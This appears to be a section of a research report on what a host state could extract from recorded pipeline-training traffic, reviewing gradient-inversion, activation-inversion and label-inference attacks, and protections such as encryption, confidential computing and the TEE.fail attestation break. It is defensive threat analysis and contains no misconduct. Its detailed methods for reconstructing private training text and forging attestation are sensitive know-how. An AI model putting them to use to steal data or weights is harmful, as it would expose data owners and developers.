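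Blagoev and colleagues provide some evidence on training without a log. Their method, CheckFree, is designed to keep a training run going after all the machines holding one stage have failed. It replaces the lost stage's weights with a weighted average of those in the two neighbouring stages, then continues training on ordinary text. In a test with a 500-million-parameter model, this worked better than copying one neighbour, and both worked much better than starting the stage from random weights.

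Recovering from each failure took little extra training. With a failure rate of 5% per hour, the reported times imply that a model of this size needed about 14,500 steps to reach the target loss, compared with 10,000 when no weights were lost. Each failure meant replacing a sixth of the model and added about 40 steps (0.4% of a normal run) if the 5% applies to each of the six stages, or about 250 steps (2.5%) if it applies to the whole pipeline.

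In a harder test, stages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed at a rate of 16% per hour for 30,000 steps. The final perplexity was 17.59 with CheckFree and 16.07 without failures. A variant that also protects the first and last stages reached 17.07.

These results suggest that a coalition missing one small stage in the middle of a model may gain little from a traffic log. They are less relevant to a single host state. Many of the failures happened early, when the lost stage had learned little, and all the remaining stages could adapt to the replacement. CheckFree also can't replace several consecutive stages, which is what the state at C would be missing.

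The log's value also depends on which site the state hosts. A state hosting site A has the text and the final weights of the first third of the model, so it can compute a₁ for any text and doesn't need old recordings of it. Its log adds only the gradients, whose usefulness is unproven. The state would therefore save little over ordinary training, and its training would cost about 78% of the original if it needed all the tokens. A state hosting site B would have similar costs unless it could recover the text.

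## Does gradient inversion recover training text from pipeline traffic?

With the training text, the host state at site B could train a substitute for A's layers on complete pairs, and the text may be sensitive in itself. *Gradient inversion* is the best-known way to reconstruct training data from the numbers that machines exchange. It has recovered whole batches of text word for word, but it works on weight gradients, which pipeline sites don't normally send each other. The sites send activation gradients instead, one for each token. These can reveal more than a weight gradient, but only to someone who has the right weights to interpret them.

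### Guessing the text until the gradients match

Most research on gradient inversion concerns *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation, or *client*, calculates weight gradients on its own data and sends them to a server, which averages them and updates the model. The attacker is usually the server or someone who intercepts its messages. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) explains that these attacks assume the attacker knows the model's full architecture and weights.

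Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that such an attacker can find a client's data by making a guess and improving it:

1. Start with a random input and a random label.
2. Run them through the model and calculate the weight gradients they would produce.
3. Measure the squared difference between these and the client's real weight gradients.
4. Adjust the input and label to reduce the difference, and repeat from step 2.

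This is like ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the data change. Tokens can't change gradually, so for text the method adjusts the vectors that represent them. At the end, it replaces each vector with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary table.

Zhu and colleagues tried gradient inversion on BERT with three sentences from a conference website. After 30 rounds, the guesses were almost identical to the originals. They present these as examples and give no recovery rate for text. The method used the gradients of every weight in the model and worked poorly on batches. A batch of N examples has N! possible orders, all with the same total gradient, so the search has no clear direction to follow. Updating one example at a time helped, but larger batches still took more rounds.

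Later attacks made the guessing easier. *iDLG* (2020) finds the label before it searches for the input. For a single example, raising the correct class's score lowers the loss, while raising any other score increases it. The label is therefore the class whose row in the last layer's weight gradient points the opposite way from all the others.

A search for the training text may find the right words but put them in the wrong order. *LAMP* (2022) addresses this by trying different word orders and using a language model to score how naturally each one reads. *DAGER* (2024), which introduces a stronger attack, reports LAMP's results against GPT-2 on short sentences. LAMP's ROUGE-1 score, the percentage overlap between the recovered words and the real ones, was 73.3 with one sentence in the batch, 26.8 with two and 8.9 with eight.

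### Exact recovery from small batches

DAGER uses the structure of a linear layer's weight gradient instead of adjusting a guess. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term contains that token's input activation to the layer. If the batch held a single token, every row of the gradient would be a multiple of that token's activation. With b tokens, every row is a weighted sum of b activations, so the rows span at most b dimensions.

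An activation has d numbers. When b is smaller than d, a vector unrelated to the batch will almost never lie in this space. DAGER can therefore test every token in the vocabulary separately and keep those whose vectors lie in it. It then builds sentences one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds the token to the partial sentence, runs the result through the first block of the model, and repeats the test using the weight gradient of the second attention layer.

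If the batch has at least d tokens, the space can include every possible vector, in which case the test rejects nothing. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on sentences from film reviews.

| Model | d | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

GPT-2's sudden drop shows the limit at d tokens. Although Llama 2 7B is a much larger model, the attack recovers more text from it because its activations are wider. DAGER perfectly recovered a 512-token extract from a legal text when it was the only text in the batch, so length alone was no obstacle. Most tests used models that classify sentences. When GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token instead, the attack missed only the last token of each sequence, which the model never takes as an input.

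### The newest attacks and larger batches

Two papers from 2026 exceed this limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the weight gradients to generate many plausible sentences, calculates the gradient that each would have produced, and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed total. The table shows results for GPT-J-6B on film reviews cut to at most 512 tokens. The score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the recovered and original texts share in the same order.

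| Reviews in the batch | LAMP | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

SOMP still recovered some text from batches of 128 reviews. DAGER did well on single reviews, so Li and Li conclude that the main difficulty comes from mixing several documents in one gradient.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, a client that sees only the average of everyone's gradients. The attacker subtracts its own contribution, reconstructs the sentences it can confirm, subtracts their gradients too, and repeats the process on what is left. In one test on Pythia-160M, the batch held 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens each, and the number of tokens was 2.7 times the model's width. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and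 repeated subtraction raised this to 100.

In the paper's headline result, the attack exactly recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from batches with up to four times as many tokens as the model's width. Recovery was even higher for some batches closer to the old limit, but fell towards zero in much larger ones. It also depended on short sequences. The attack recovered every sentence exactly when the maximum length was 48 tokens, but far fewer at 96, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. The full method works only on models that run attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, which GPT-2 and Llama don't.

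In the same tests, DAGER and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly, even from small batches. Exact matching understates how much DAGER recovered, because a sentence missing only its last token counts as a failure. The team also had to write its own version of SOMP.

Frontier training is far outside the range of all these attacks. In the Llama 3 405B configuration used in earlier examples, a batch contains about 16.8 million tokens and an activation has 16,384 numbers, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. In the 80.2% result, the ratio was at most 4 to 1. This is a limit of known methods and doesn't prove that the text is unrecoverable, because the complete weight gradient has 406 billion numbers, more than enough to encode 16.8 million tokens.

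### Why the attacks don't fit a pipeline

*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) explains why an attacker at one stage of a pipeline can't simply use gradient inversion. Gradient inversion guesses the text and checks whether the guess would produce the observed gradients. That calculation needs the whole model, but the attacker has only some of the layers and gradients. Dai, Lu and Zhou attacked the activations instead and recovered most of the text.

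DAGER needs less than the earlier attacks, since it uses only the start of the model and the weight gradients of the first two attention layers. Those are all at site A, whose host already has the text. The state at B has the weight gradients of its own layers, but they add nothing to its log, because B's chips calculate them from a₁, g₂ and weights that the state also holds. Applying DAGER's test at B would also add nothing, because the test identifies which activations entered a layer, and the log already lists those that entered B.

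A few arrangements do send weight gradients between countries. Sites A and C may combine their gradients for a shared vocabulary matrix, but both already have the text. The risk would be more serious if two countries each held a copy of the first stage and processed different halves of every batch, because they would normally exchange weight gradients and each could try to reconstruct the other's half. In the Llama example, the number of tokens in a half-batch is 512 times the model's width, which is far too many for current attacks to succeed.

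### What a weight gradient hides and a traffic log doesn't

Large batches protect text from gradient inversion because the weight gradient adds all the tokens together. A traffic log stores them separately.

Suppose site B consisted of one linear layer, which multiplies a₁ by a matrix W to give a₂. For each token t, B receives an activation a₁(t) from A and an activation gradient g₂(t) from C. The weight gradient is

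∂L/∂W = Σₜ g₂(t) a₁(t)ᵀ.

Each term in the sum is a matrix, made by multiplying every number in g₂(t) by every number in a₁(t). Here is a batch of two tokens with activations of length 2:

| | a₁ | g₂ | Rows of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) and (1, 2) |
| Token 2 | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) and (−3, −1) |
| Weight gradient | | | (4, 3) and (−2, 1) |

A federated-learning server would receive only the bottom row and couldn't work out the activations from it, because other batches give the same total. For example, two tokens with activations (4, 3) and (−2, 1) and gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) give that total. So would any two activations that don't lie on the same line through the origin, given the right gradients. DAGER fails for this reason when a batch has as many tokens as an activation has numbers, as this one does.

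The state at B would have the a₁ and g₂ columns in its log, so it would not have to separate individual tokens from a sum. A batch of 16.8 million tokens would produce 16.8 million separate pairs. A bigger batch would make the log longer without making any one token harder to pick out. Compression of the kind used in ResBM wouldn't change this, because each token still has its own code.

Real stages have many layers, most of them nonlinear. But B's chips compute a similar pair for every linear layer in the stage, and the state could recompute these pairs from its log and its copy of the weights.

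Separate vectors must still be translated into tokens. DAGER can do this because it works at the start of the model, where each token has a known vector. But by the time a₁ reaches site B, a third of the model has transformed it and mixed in information about earlier tokens. The gradient g₂ has passed backward through C's layers.

### Reading tokens from activation gradients

At the very end of the model, the translation is easy. Let h be the last activation before the model makes its prediction. The model has an output vector w for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by how well its w matches h. Shrikanth and colleagues derive the gradient for one prediction:

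∂L/∂h = Σᵥ pᵥwᵥ − w_y,

where pᵥ is the probability the model gave to token v, and y is the token that actually came next. In words, the gradient is the average output vector, weighted by probability, minus the output vector of the correct token.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average output vector is then (0.3, 0.1).

| Next token | Probability | Output vector | Gradient if this token is correct |
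|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 50% | (1, 0) | (−0.7, 0.1) |
| dog | 30% | (0, 1) | (0.3, −0.9) |
| mat | 20% | (−1, −1) | (1.3, 1.1) |

Each possible next token gives a different gradient, so anyone who knows h and the output vectors can identify the token from the gradient alone. In a three-site pipeline, only site C sees this gradient directly, and C already has the labels. The state at B receives it only after it passes back through C's layers, where attention adds gradients from later predictions. Someone who knew C's weights could still calculate the gradient that each possible answer would produce and see which one matched g₂.

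*Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach with an attack called EXACT. In the setup it studies, a server runs the first and larger part of a network and sends its activations to a user's device. The device adds private facts about the user, runs the last few layers and returns the activation gradient. The label, such as whether the user clicked on an ad, is also private.

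The server follows the protocol and records one gradient for each user. It then tries every combination of private facts and label, and picks the combination whose gradient is closest to the recorded one. It has the weights of the layers on the device but receives no weight gradients. The team trained each network before attacking examples that were not in its training data.

The three datasets were census records (Adult Income), a Portuguese bank's marketing calls (Bank Marketing) and ad clicks from the shopping site Taobao. The table below gives F1 scores, where 1 means perfect recovery. The columns without gradients give the better of two guesses, one based on the server's own data and the other on its activations.

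| Dataset | Private facts, with gradients | Without gradients | Label, with gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.99–1.00 | 0.26–0.79 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.93–0.98 | 0.13–0.76 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Taobao | 0.80–0.90 | 0.12–0.45 | 1 | 0.03 |

The server could infer far more with the gradients than it could guess without them. The attack became less accurate when it had more attributes to recover. When all seven categorical attributes in the census data were private, their scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.81. The attack still always recovered the correct label, which matters most here because the labels in language-model training are the text.

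### What EXACT would need to work on text

The number of possibilities is much larger for text. The main census test had only 840 combinations per person and took 16.8 seconds. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and the gradient at each position also depends on the labels at later positions. An attacker couldn't feasibly try every possible sequence, but could find the labels one at a time by working backward from the last position. The gradient there depends on only one unknown label, and once the attacker has found it, the gradient before it also has only one unknown. By brute force, a sequence of 8,192 tokens would take about a billion trials, which is a lot of computing for one document but possible. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smarter searches could shorten their attack, and the same may be true for text.

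The missing weights are a much bigger obstacle. EXACT assumes that the attacker has the layers on the other side of the boundary, which the state at B lacks. UnSplit inferred labels perfectly without those layers, but only when the missing part was a single output layer, whereas C's stage would contain dozens of layers.

A substitute for C's layers probably wouldn't be accurate enough either. EXACT needs the calculated gradients to match the recorded ones very closely. When it took a vote among the five closest combinations instead of using the single best one, the score for a person's race in the census data fell from 0.99 to 0.24. Adding a little noise to the gradients also made the attack fail. A substitute's gradients could easily differ from the originals by more than this, even if it predicted text well.

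The state could get the real weights if the partners later published the finished model or someone leaked it. Those weights would fit only the last part of the log, recorded when C's layers had almost stopped changing. Once it had the real weights, the state would no longer need substitute layers, but it might still want the training text.

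## Can training text be read from the recorded activations?

*Activation inversion* means reconstructing a model's input text from its internal activations. It works very well for someone who has the weights of the layers that produced the activations. The host state at site B records the activations a₁ but lacks site A's layers. In the closest published test on pipeline training, the attacker compensated for the missing layers by using a public model very similar to the one being trained. For a model trained from scratch, there may be no similar public model.

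### Why different texts give different activations

Different texts almost never produce identical activations in a decoder-only language model, even though every layer normalises and mixes its inputs. Such models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if developers draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution and train by gradient descent, the probability that any two different texts produce the same activation at their last token is zero.

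A toy model with a single weight w shows the idea. Suppose one text produces the activation w and another produces w². The two are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a random draw from a continuous range will miss both values. The full proof has three steps:

1. For any two texts, the squared distance between their activations is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
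2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the two texts rules out the first case, and random starting weights avoid the second.
3. Gradient descent can't squeeze a region of weights with positive volume into a set with none, so the result survives any finite number of training steps.

The theorem rests on assumptions that real training runs only partly meet. It covers plain gradient descent, with or without small batches, whereas developers of large models generally use optimizers such as AdamW. It requires smooth components, but a mixture-of-experts model makes an abrupt choice of experts for each token. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. Even a proof that two activations differ does not show that they differ by enough to tell apart.

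Tests suggest that activations from different texts differ enough to tell the texts apart. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of texts and found no pair with the same last-token activation. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end, all above the 0.000001 threshold they set for a match. For two smaller models, they took the ten texts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each. More than 343 billion further comparisons per model again produced no match.

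### Recovering a text one token at a time

The same article introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the text exactly. It needs the weights of every layer up to the recorded one and the activation of every token at that layer. A traffic log contains the activations but not the weights.

SIPIT recovers the text one token at a time. At each position, it adds a candidate token to the text recovered so far, runs the result through the layers and compares the calculated activation with the recorded one. If they match, it keeps the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise it tries another candidate. This works because the activation at a position doesn't depend on later tokens, so SIPIT only has to find one unknown token at a time.

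Suppose SIPIT has already recovered "the" and the next recorded activation is (1.9, 0.1):

| Candidate | Calculated activation | Distance from the recorded one |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 0.14 |
| dog | (0, 2) | 2.69 |
| mat | (2, 1) | 0.91 |

The match with "cat" isn't perfect, but a second theorem shows that recovery still succeeds if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Here "cat" and "mat" are 1 apart, so the method tolerates any error below 0.5.

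SIPIT needs at most as many trials as the length of the text multiplied by the vocabulary size, and usually far fewer, because it uses derivatives to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with 3,890 seconds for random guessing. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all 50 texts of 10 tokens. For Llama, it tried an average of about 270 tokens per position, or 0.21% of the vocabulary.

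At that rate, recovering a whole log exactly would take a lot of computation. If site A held a third of Llama 3 405B, 270 trials would take about 7 × 10¹³ operations for each token, about 30 times as many as the original training used per token. Fifty billion tokens would need about 10% of the original run's computation. The state could instead decode only selected documents, or use a language model to rank the most likely next words and so need fewer trials. Nikolaou and colleagues cite an earlier method that ranks candidates this way.

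### Which words are hardest to recover

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied a slower method that makes the errors easier to analyse. For each position, the method adjusts a free vector by gradient descent until the model's output matches the recorded activation, then looks for a real token near that vector. The tests used the last layer of GPT-2 Small and 10-token extracts from web pages.

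The method recovered 66.9% of extracts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 extracts used to compare the methods and was about 47 times faster than the first method with the higher limits.

The errors were mostly in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. These tokens have similar vectors, so a small inaccuracy can turn one into another. The vectors for names, numbers and technical terms are further apart, and the method almost always got these right. The most sensitive words in a document may therefore be the easiest to recover, and a reader can often fill in missing common words.

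An attacker can also tell, without seeing the original text, when a recovery has failed. After a wrong token, the calculated activations stop matching the recorded ones, and by the end of an extract the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. The attacker could therefore discard faulty texts before training on the rest.

### Depth, rounding and noise

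In the three-site pipeline, a₁ has already passed through a third of the model. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of depth protects the text from an attacker who has the weights. For deep layers, the paper's method searches for a combination of about 4,000 basis vectors at each position instead of choosing directly among vocabulary tokens. It adjusts all positions together, so it lacks SIPIT's guarantee of an exact answer.

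The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, on texts of up to 63 tokens. The F1 score combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that were recovered, and a perfect score is 100.

| Layer recorded | F1 score | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

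Layer 2 was shallow enough for a simpler search. Results generally get worse with depth, but F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which suggests that the difficulty is partly due to the search. SIPIT took only slightly longer on deeper layers of GPT-2 Small. Depth seems to make the text harder to find without removing it from the activations.

Using a larger model did not clearly protect the text either. Dong and colleagues recovered long descriptions of mental-health problems from the middle layer of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, with an F1 score of 88.3. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu et al., 2025) reports recovering 88.4% of tokens correctly on Llama-65B. The attacker in that paper is one participant in a chain of machines running a finished model, and it uses the activations it receives from the previous participant.

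Rounding is unlikely to help much. SIPIT scored perfectly on Mistral and Llama models with 4-bit weights, although rounding the weights is not the same as rounding the traffic. Dong and colleagues tested quantisation, dropout and two kinds of added noise as defences. Against their attacks on models with unknown weights, each defence either failed or seriously damaged the model's output. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) presents a newer defence that trains the model to put less information about the text into its activations, which reduces attack success by up to 35%.

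Compression designed for slow links would also leave more than enough bits to identify each token. ResBM compresses each token's activation to 32 numbers, or 512 bits at 16 bits each, while 17 bits are enough to identify one token in Llama 3's vocabulary. No one has tested whether text is as easy to recover from these compressed activations as from full ones.

### The closest test on pipeline training

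The experiments described so far all used finished models, but Dai and colleagues attacked models during training, from a position much like site B's. They split each model into six stages, and the attacker at the third stage recorded its incoming activations, which had passed through about a third of the layers. The attacker followed the training protocol and had no weights from the earlier stages.

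The victims were fine-tuning public models on private data, so the attacker could download the weights from which they had started. The *Activation Inversion Attack* used them in three steps:

1. Run public Wikipedia text through the early layers of the downloaded model, and save each text with its activations.
2. Train a separate network, the *inverter*, to turn these activations back into text.
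3. Give the inverter the activations recorded during the private training.

The victim models were trained for five epochs on the same private data. Dai and colleagues overfitted them to move their activations as far as possible from those of the public model. The inverter still recovered most of the words. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Private data | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
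|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal records | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scientific papers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Web pages | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| The Pile (a mixture of sources) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A high score for words doesn't guarantee that a phone number is right, so the team also counted how many personal details the inverter recovered without an error:

| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
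|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Social security number | 76% | 57% | 38% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Bitcoin address | 22% | 4% | 3% |

The article's introduction attributes the 62% figure for email addresses to GPT2-XL, but its results table attributes it to Bloom-7B1. In either case, the team recovered far more from the activations than by prompting the fine-tuned models, where the best result for email addresses was 18%.

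The attack worked about equally well on models with between 355 million and 7.1 billion parameters, but it was less accurate when the attacker held a later stage of the pipeline. Fine-tuning had barely changed the activations in the early layers but had changed those in later layers much more, so the inverter's training examples represented the later activations less well. This effect differs from the search problem in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and it matters more for a model trained from scratch, because every layer changes substantially during training.

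The inverter's success also depended on its design. An inverter designed like a different model family recovered text from the public model's activations almost perfectly after training, but failed on the victim model's. For LLaMA3-8B's personal records, its perplexity was about 2,000, compared with 13 for an inverter of the matching design. A host state would know the right design, but the result shows that a modest change in the activations can make an inverter fail badly. The experiments did not include any defences.

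Yao and Li reach almost the opposite conclusion about a similar situation in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*. Their attacker also has the public starting weights, but it guesses the text and the updated weights together, as UnSplit does. Of the models they tried, the attack worked only on GPT-2, only in the first training iteration, and only with one transformer layer on the victim's side.

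An inverter that Dai and colleagues trained on Wikipedia could recover scientific papers and personal records. For fine-tuning, their results largely refute Yao and Li's argument that an attacker has no text similar enough to the private data to train an inverter. Yao and Li did not test inverters themselves. Similarity still matters. An inverter that Dong and colleagues trained on general chatbot requests scored 90.8 on mental-health descriptions from Llama-3.3-70B, but only 60.4 on programming problems.

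### Why a new model is different

If the model is trained from scratch, the state at site B needs A's layers or a good copy of them to read the text from a₁, but it needs the text to train a copy by distillation.

The recorded activations alone are not enough to identify the training text. If the project swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout the text and also swapped the two words' vectors in site A's vocabulary table, site A would send exactly the same activations. If site C swapped its output vectors for the two words too, the gradients would also be the same. This is true of any rearrangement of the vocabulary, so no one could identify the real text even from infinitely long logs. The injectivity theorem doesn't contradict this, because it applies to different texts processed with the same fixed weights.

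This protection is weaker than it may seem, because only the real arrangement would read like normal language. Codebreakers use this fact to solve simple substitution ciphers. The log would also contain some of the statistics they rely on, since two sequences that begin with the same words in the same training step produce nearly identical activations until the words differ. Decoding a language model's activations this way would be much harder than solving such a cipher, and none of these studies attempts it.

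A different public model would probably be of little use. Dong and colleagues found that activations from separately trained models form distinct groups, which made a model's family easy to identify. Their search method needed accurate weights, and even a close relative worked poorly. They trained a copy of Llama-3 to imitate the activations of a medical model derived from it, then used the copy to attack the medical model. The best F1 score on mental-health descriptions was 43, compared with more than 90 with the exact weights. For Llama-3.1, the best score was 31.

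The state might also build up a copy gradually, by using a rough substitute for A's layers to recover a little text, training the substitute on that text and repeating the process. Under SIPIT's error bound, the error in the substitute's activations would have to be within half the distance between the two closest candidates. Otherwise, the search could choose a wrong token and then get later tokens wrong too. It is unknown how much text the state would need to start. A good first experiment would be to train a small model from random weights, give an observer in the middle of the pipeline a few known documents, and measure how much of the remaining text it could recover.

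### What would break the circle

The circular problem disappears if the state has one more piece of information. The table lists the main possibilities.

| What the state at B also has | What it could do | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| The text, from a software setting or another site's log | Train a substitute for A's layers immediately | Layer-wise distillation |
| A's exact weights from the time of recording | Recover text exactly | Nikolaou and colleagues, on finished models |
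| A public model close to the one in training | Train an inverter and read most of the text | Dai and colleagues, on fine-tuning |
| Several thousand texts with their activations | Train an inverter for similar text | Dong and colleagues, on finished models |

The approach in the last row needs surprisingly little data. Dong and colleagues trained their inverter for long texts on fewer than 9,500 examples. They got the activations by running their own texts through the model. The state at B can't run texts through A's layers, but a partner in the project might have a legitimate copy of the training data. If it also knew the order in which site A used the documents, it could match them to the log, so the order would need as much protection as the text.

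Knowing A's starting weights could be even more damaging. The state could use them to recover the first batch of text. It could then use the text, the weights and the gradient g₁ that B sends to A to compute A's updated weights, recover the second batch with those, and so on. It would end up with a copy of A's layers as well as the text. This wouldn't work if A and C share a vocabulary matrix, because B doesn't see C's part of the update.

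None of the experiments in these studies follows the updates in this way. Doing so for a full pre-training run would take a great deal of computation, and small numerical differences could accumulate until the copy no longer matched. Fine-tuning would be a more realistic target because it uses much less data. If a project starts from a public model, A's starting weights are already public. A project that starts from random weights could accidentally reveal A's starting weights if every site knows the *random seed*, the number from which software generates them. Site A should choose its own seed and keep it secret.

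If the partners later published the model, the state could also train an inverter on the published weights and apply it to old recordings. Differences between models seem to degrade an inverter less than a direct search, since one that Dong and colleagues transferred to Llama-3 still scored 78.6 on mental-health descriptions. No one has tested how far back in a pre-training log an inverter would work.

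### What the text would be worth to a host state

With the text, the state at B could distil A's layers and train a substitute for C's by ordinary next-token prediction. Without the text, it would have to train replacements on both sides of its own stage, which would take about 89% of the original run's computation if it needed all the tokens. With a good copy of A's layers, it would only need to run the first two thirds of the model forwards and train the last third, which would take about 56%. Distilling A's layers on 50 billion tokens would add 0.1%. But recovering the text could take far more computation than that unless the state had an inverter or an efficient way to rank candidates.

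The text could also be valuable in itself. Much of a pre-training dataset comes from public web pages, so developers often keep secret which pages they chose, how they cleaned them and in what proportions they mixed them. The state could learn a lot about these choices from a small sample of the log. Later training uses more text that developers write or generate themselves, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. Copying that text would help the state train its own models, even if it never completed the missing stages.

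Private data is a more serious concern. If partners trained the model on medical records or government documents, even a poor reconstruction could reveal something important. In one of Yao and Li's examples, only 12% of the tokens were correct, but the reconstruction still included the phrase "Oerlikon light AA guns". Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the text itself, and should have the same data-protection duties. Their argument concerns prompts sent to finished models, but it applies at least as strongly to partners who send activations of private training data across a border.

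## Which protections reduce what the traffic reveals?

Confidential computing is the only practical protection that could hide both the traffic and a stage's weights from a host state. It is meant to stop a machine's owner from reading the data on its chips, but researchers with physical access to the machines have broken it. Other protections either work against different attackers or make the recorded data slightly less useful.

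### Encrypting the link

Encrypting the connection between two sites hides the contents of the traffic from anyone who taps the cable, and it takes little processing power. The usual method is AES-GCM, which also detects tampering. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one processor core could encrypt up to 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-GCM. In the Llama 3 405B example, 88 gigabytes per second cross a boundary in each direction, so seven cores would be enough for each stream. Compressed traffic would need fewer. The size and timing of the messages could still reveal the batch schedule and any interruptions to the run.

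Each host state has the key at its own site and could pass it, or the decrypted log, to another government. Even the protection against outsiders therefore depends on every host wanting to keep them out.

### Chips that keep out their owner

Confidential computing extends encryption to data inside the machine. The software runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the operating system and the machine's owner can't read. The hardware encrypts the main processor's memory and the data passing between the processor and the AI chips, or from one AI chip to another.

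A partner can check this protection remotely through *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded. Site A would ask site B for this report before sending any activations. If the report was correct, A would encrypt the activations so that only a key held inside B's protected area could decrypt them. The host state would then record only ciphertext, and it couldn't copy the weights of B's stage either.

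Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown by running the same jobs with the protection on and off on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. A mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters took 11% longer. The delay came from encrypting the results that chips combine within each layer, while the calculations ran at full speed. They judged that traffic between pipeline stages adds almost no delay.

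These figures cover one server, but a site in a frontier run would have thousands of chips in many servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct path between an AI chip and the network, so data has to go through the main processor at about 10 gigabytes per second per chip. This is still much faster than the long-distance links in *CrossPipe*, which carried at most 0.6 gigabytes per second. But servers within a site exchange far more data than separate sites do, so a full run might slow down by much more than 13%. A new hardware standard, TDISP, could restore the direct path, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested doesn't support it yet.

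### What physical access changes

Asad and Grunseid say the hardware also keeps out people with physical access, but they tested its speed and not its security. By contrast, *PAL*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about AI models with Intel and NVIDIA hardware, explicitly excludes physical attacks from the threats it covers, such as attaching a device to the memory bus or swapping a GPU, either of which a host state could do.

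In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed a physical attack called TEE.fail. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. SC Media reports that the attack works because Intel and AMD chips use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data in the same place into the same ciphertext. The attacker can use the resulting patterns to extract secret keys. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, and says it takes only three minutes. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner would normally have.

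The stolen keys include the ones that sign attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can use them to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads with no protection. Site B could therefore send A a valid report while running the software on unprotected chips. A would not detect this and would send activations that the state could read. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix.

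Besides memory, a GPU's electromagnetic emissions and caches can also be weak points. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, cites earlier attacks that used one or the other.

Confidential computing would still make recording harder. A state that could otherwise copy data with ordinary software would have to tamper with the servers, and foreign inspectors might notice. But the partners would have to trust the manufacturers, because attestation relies on keys from Intel and NVIDIA. Both are American companies, which is a problem if the partners' main worry is the United States, as it is in Forethought's proposal.

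*Homomorphic encryption* removes the need to trust the hardware, because a machine can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It requires much more computation, which Shabbir and colleagues say can make it impractical for devices with limited resources. A frontier training run already uses about as much computing power as its developers can afford, so it also has little capacity for the extra computation.

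### Adding noise

A site could add random noise to its activations before sending them. *Differential privacy* is a way of choosing the amount of noise so that the result comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let X and X′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the noisy process that produces the traffic. For any set S of possible results, the guarantee is

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

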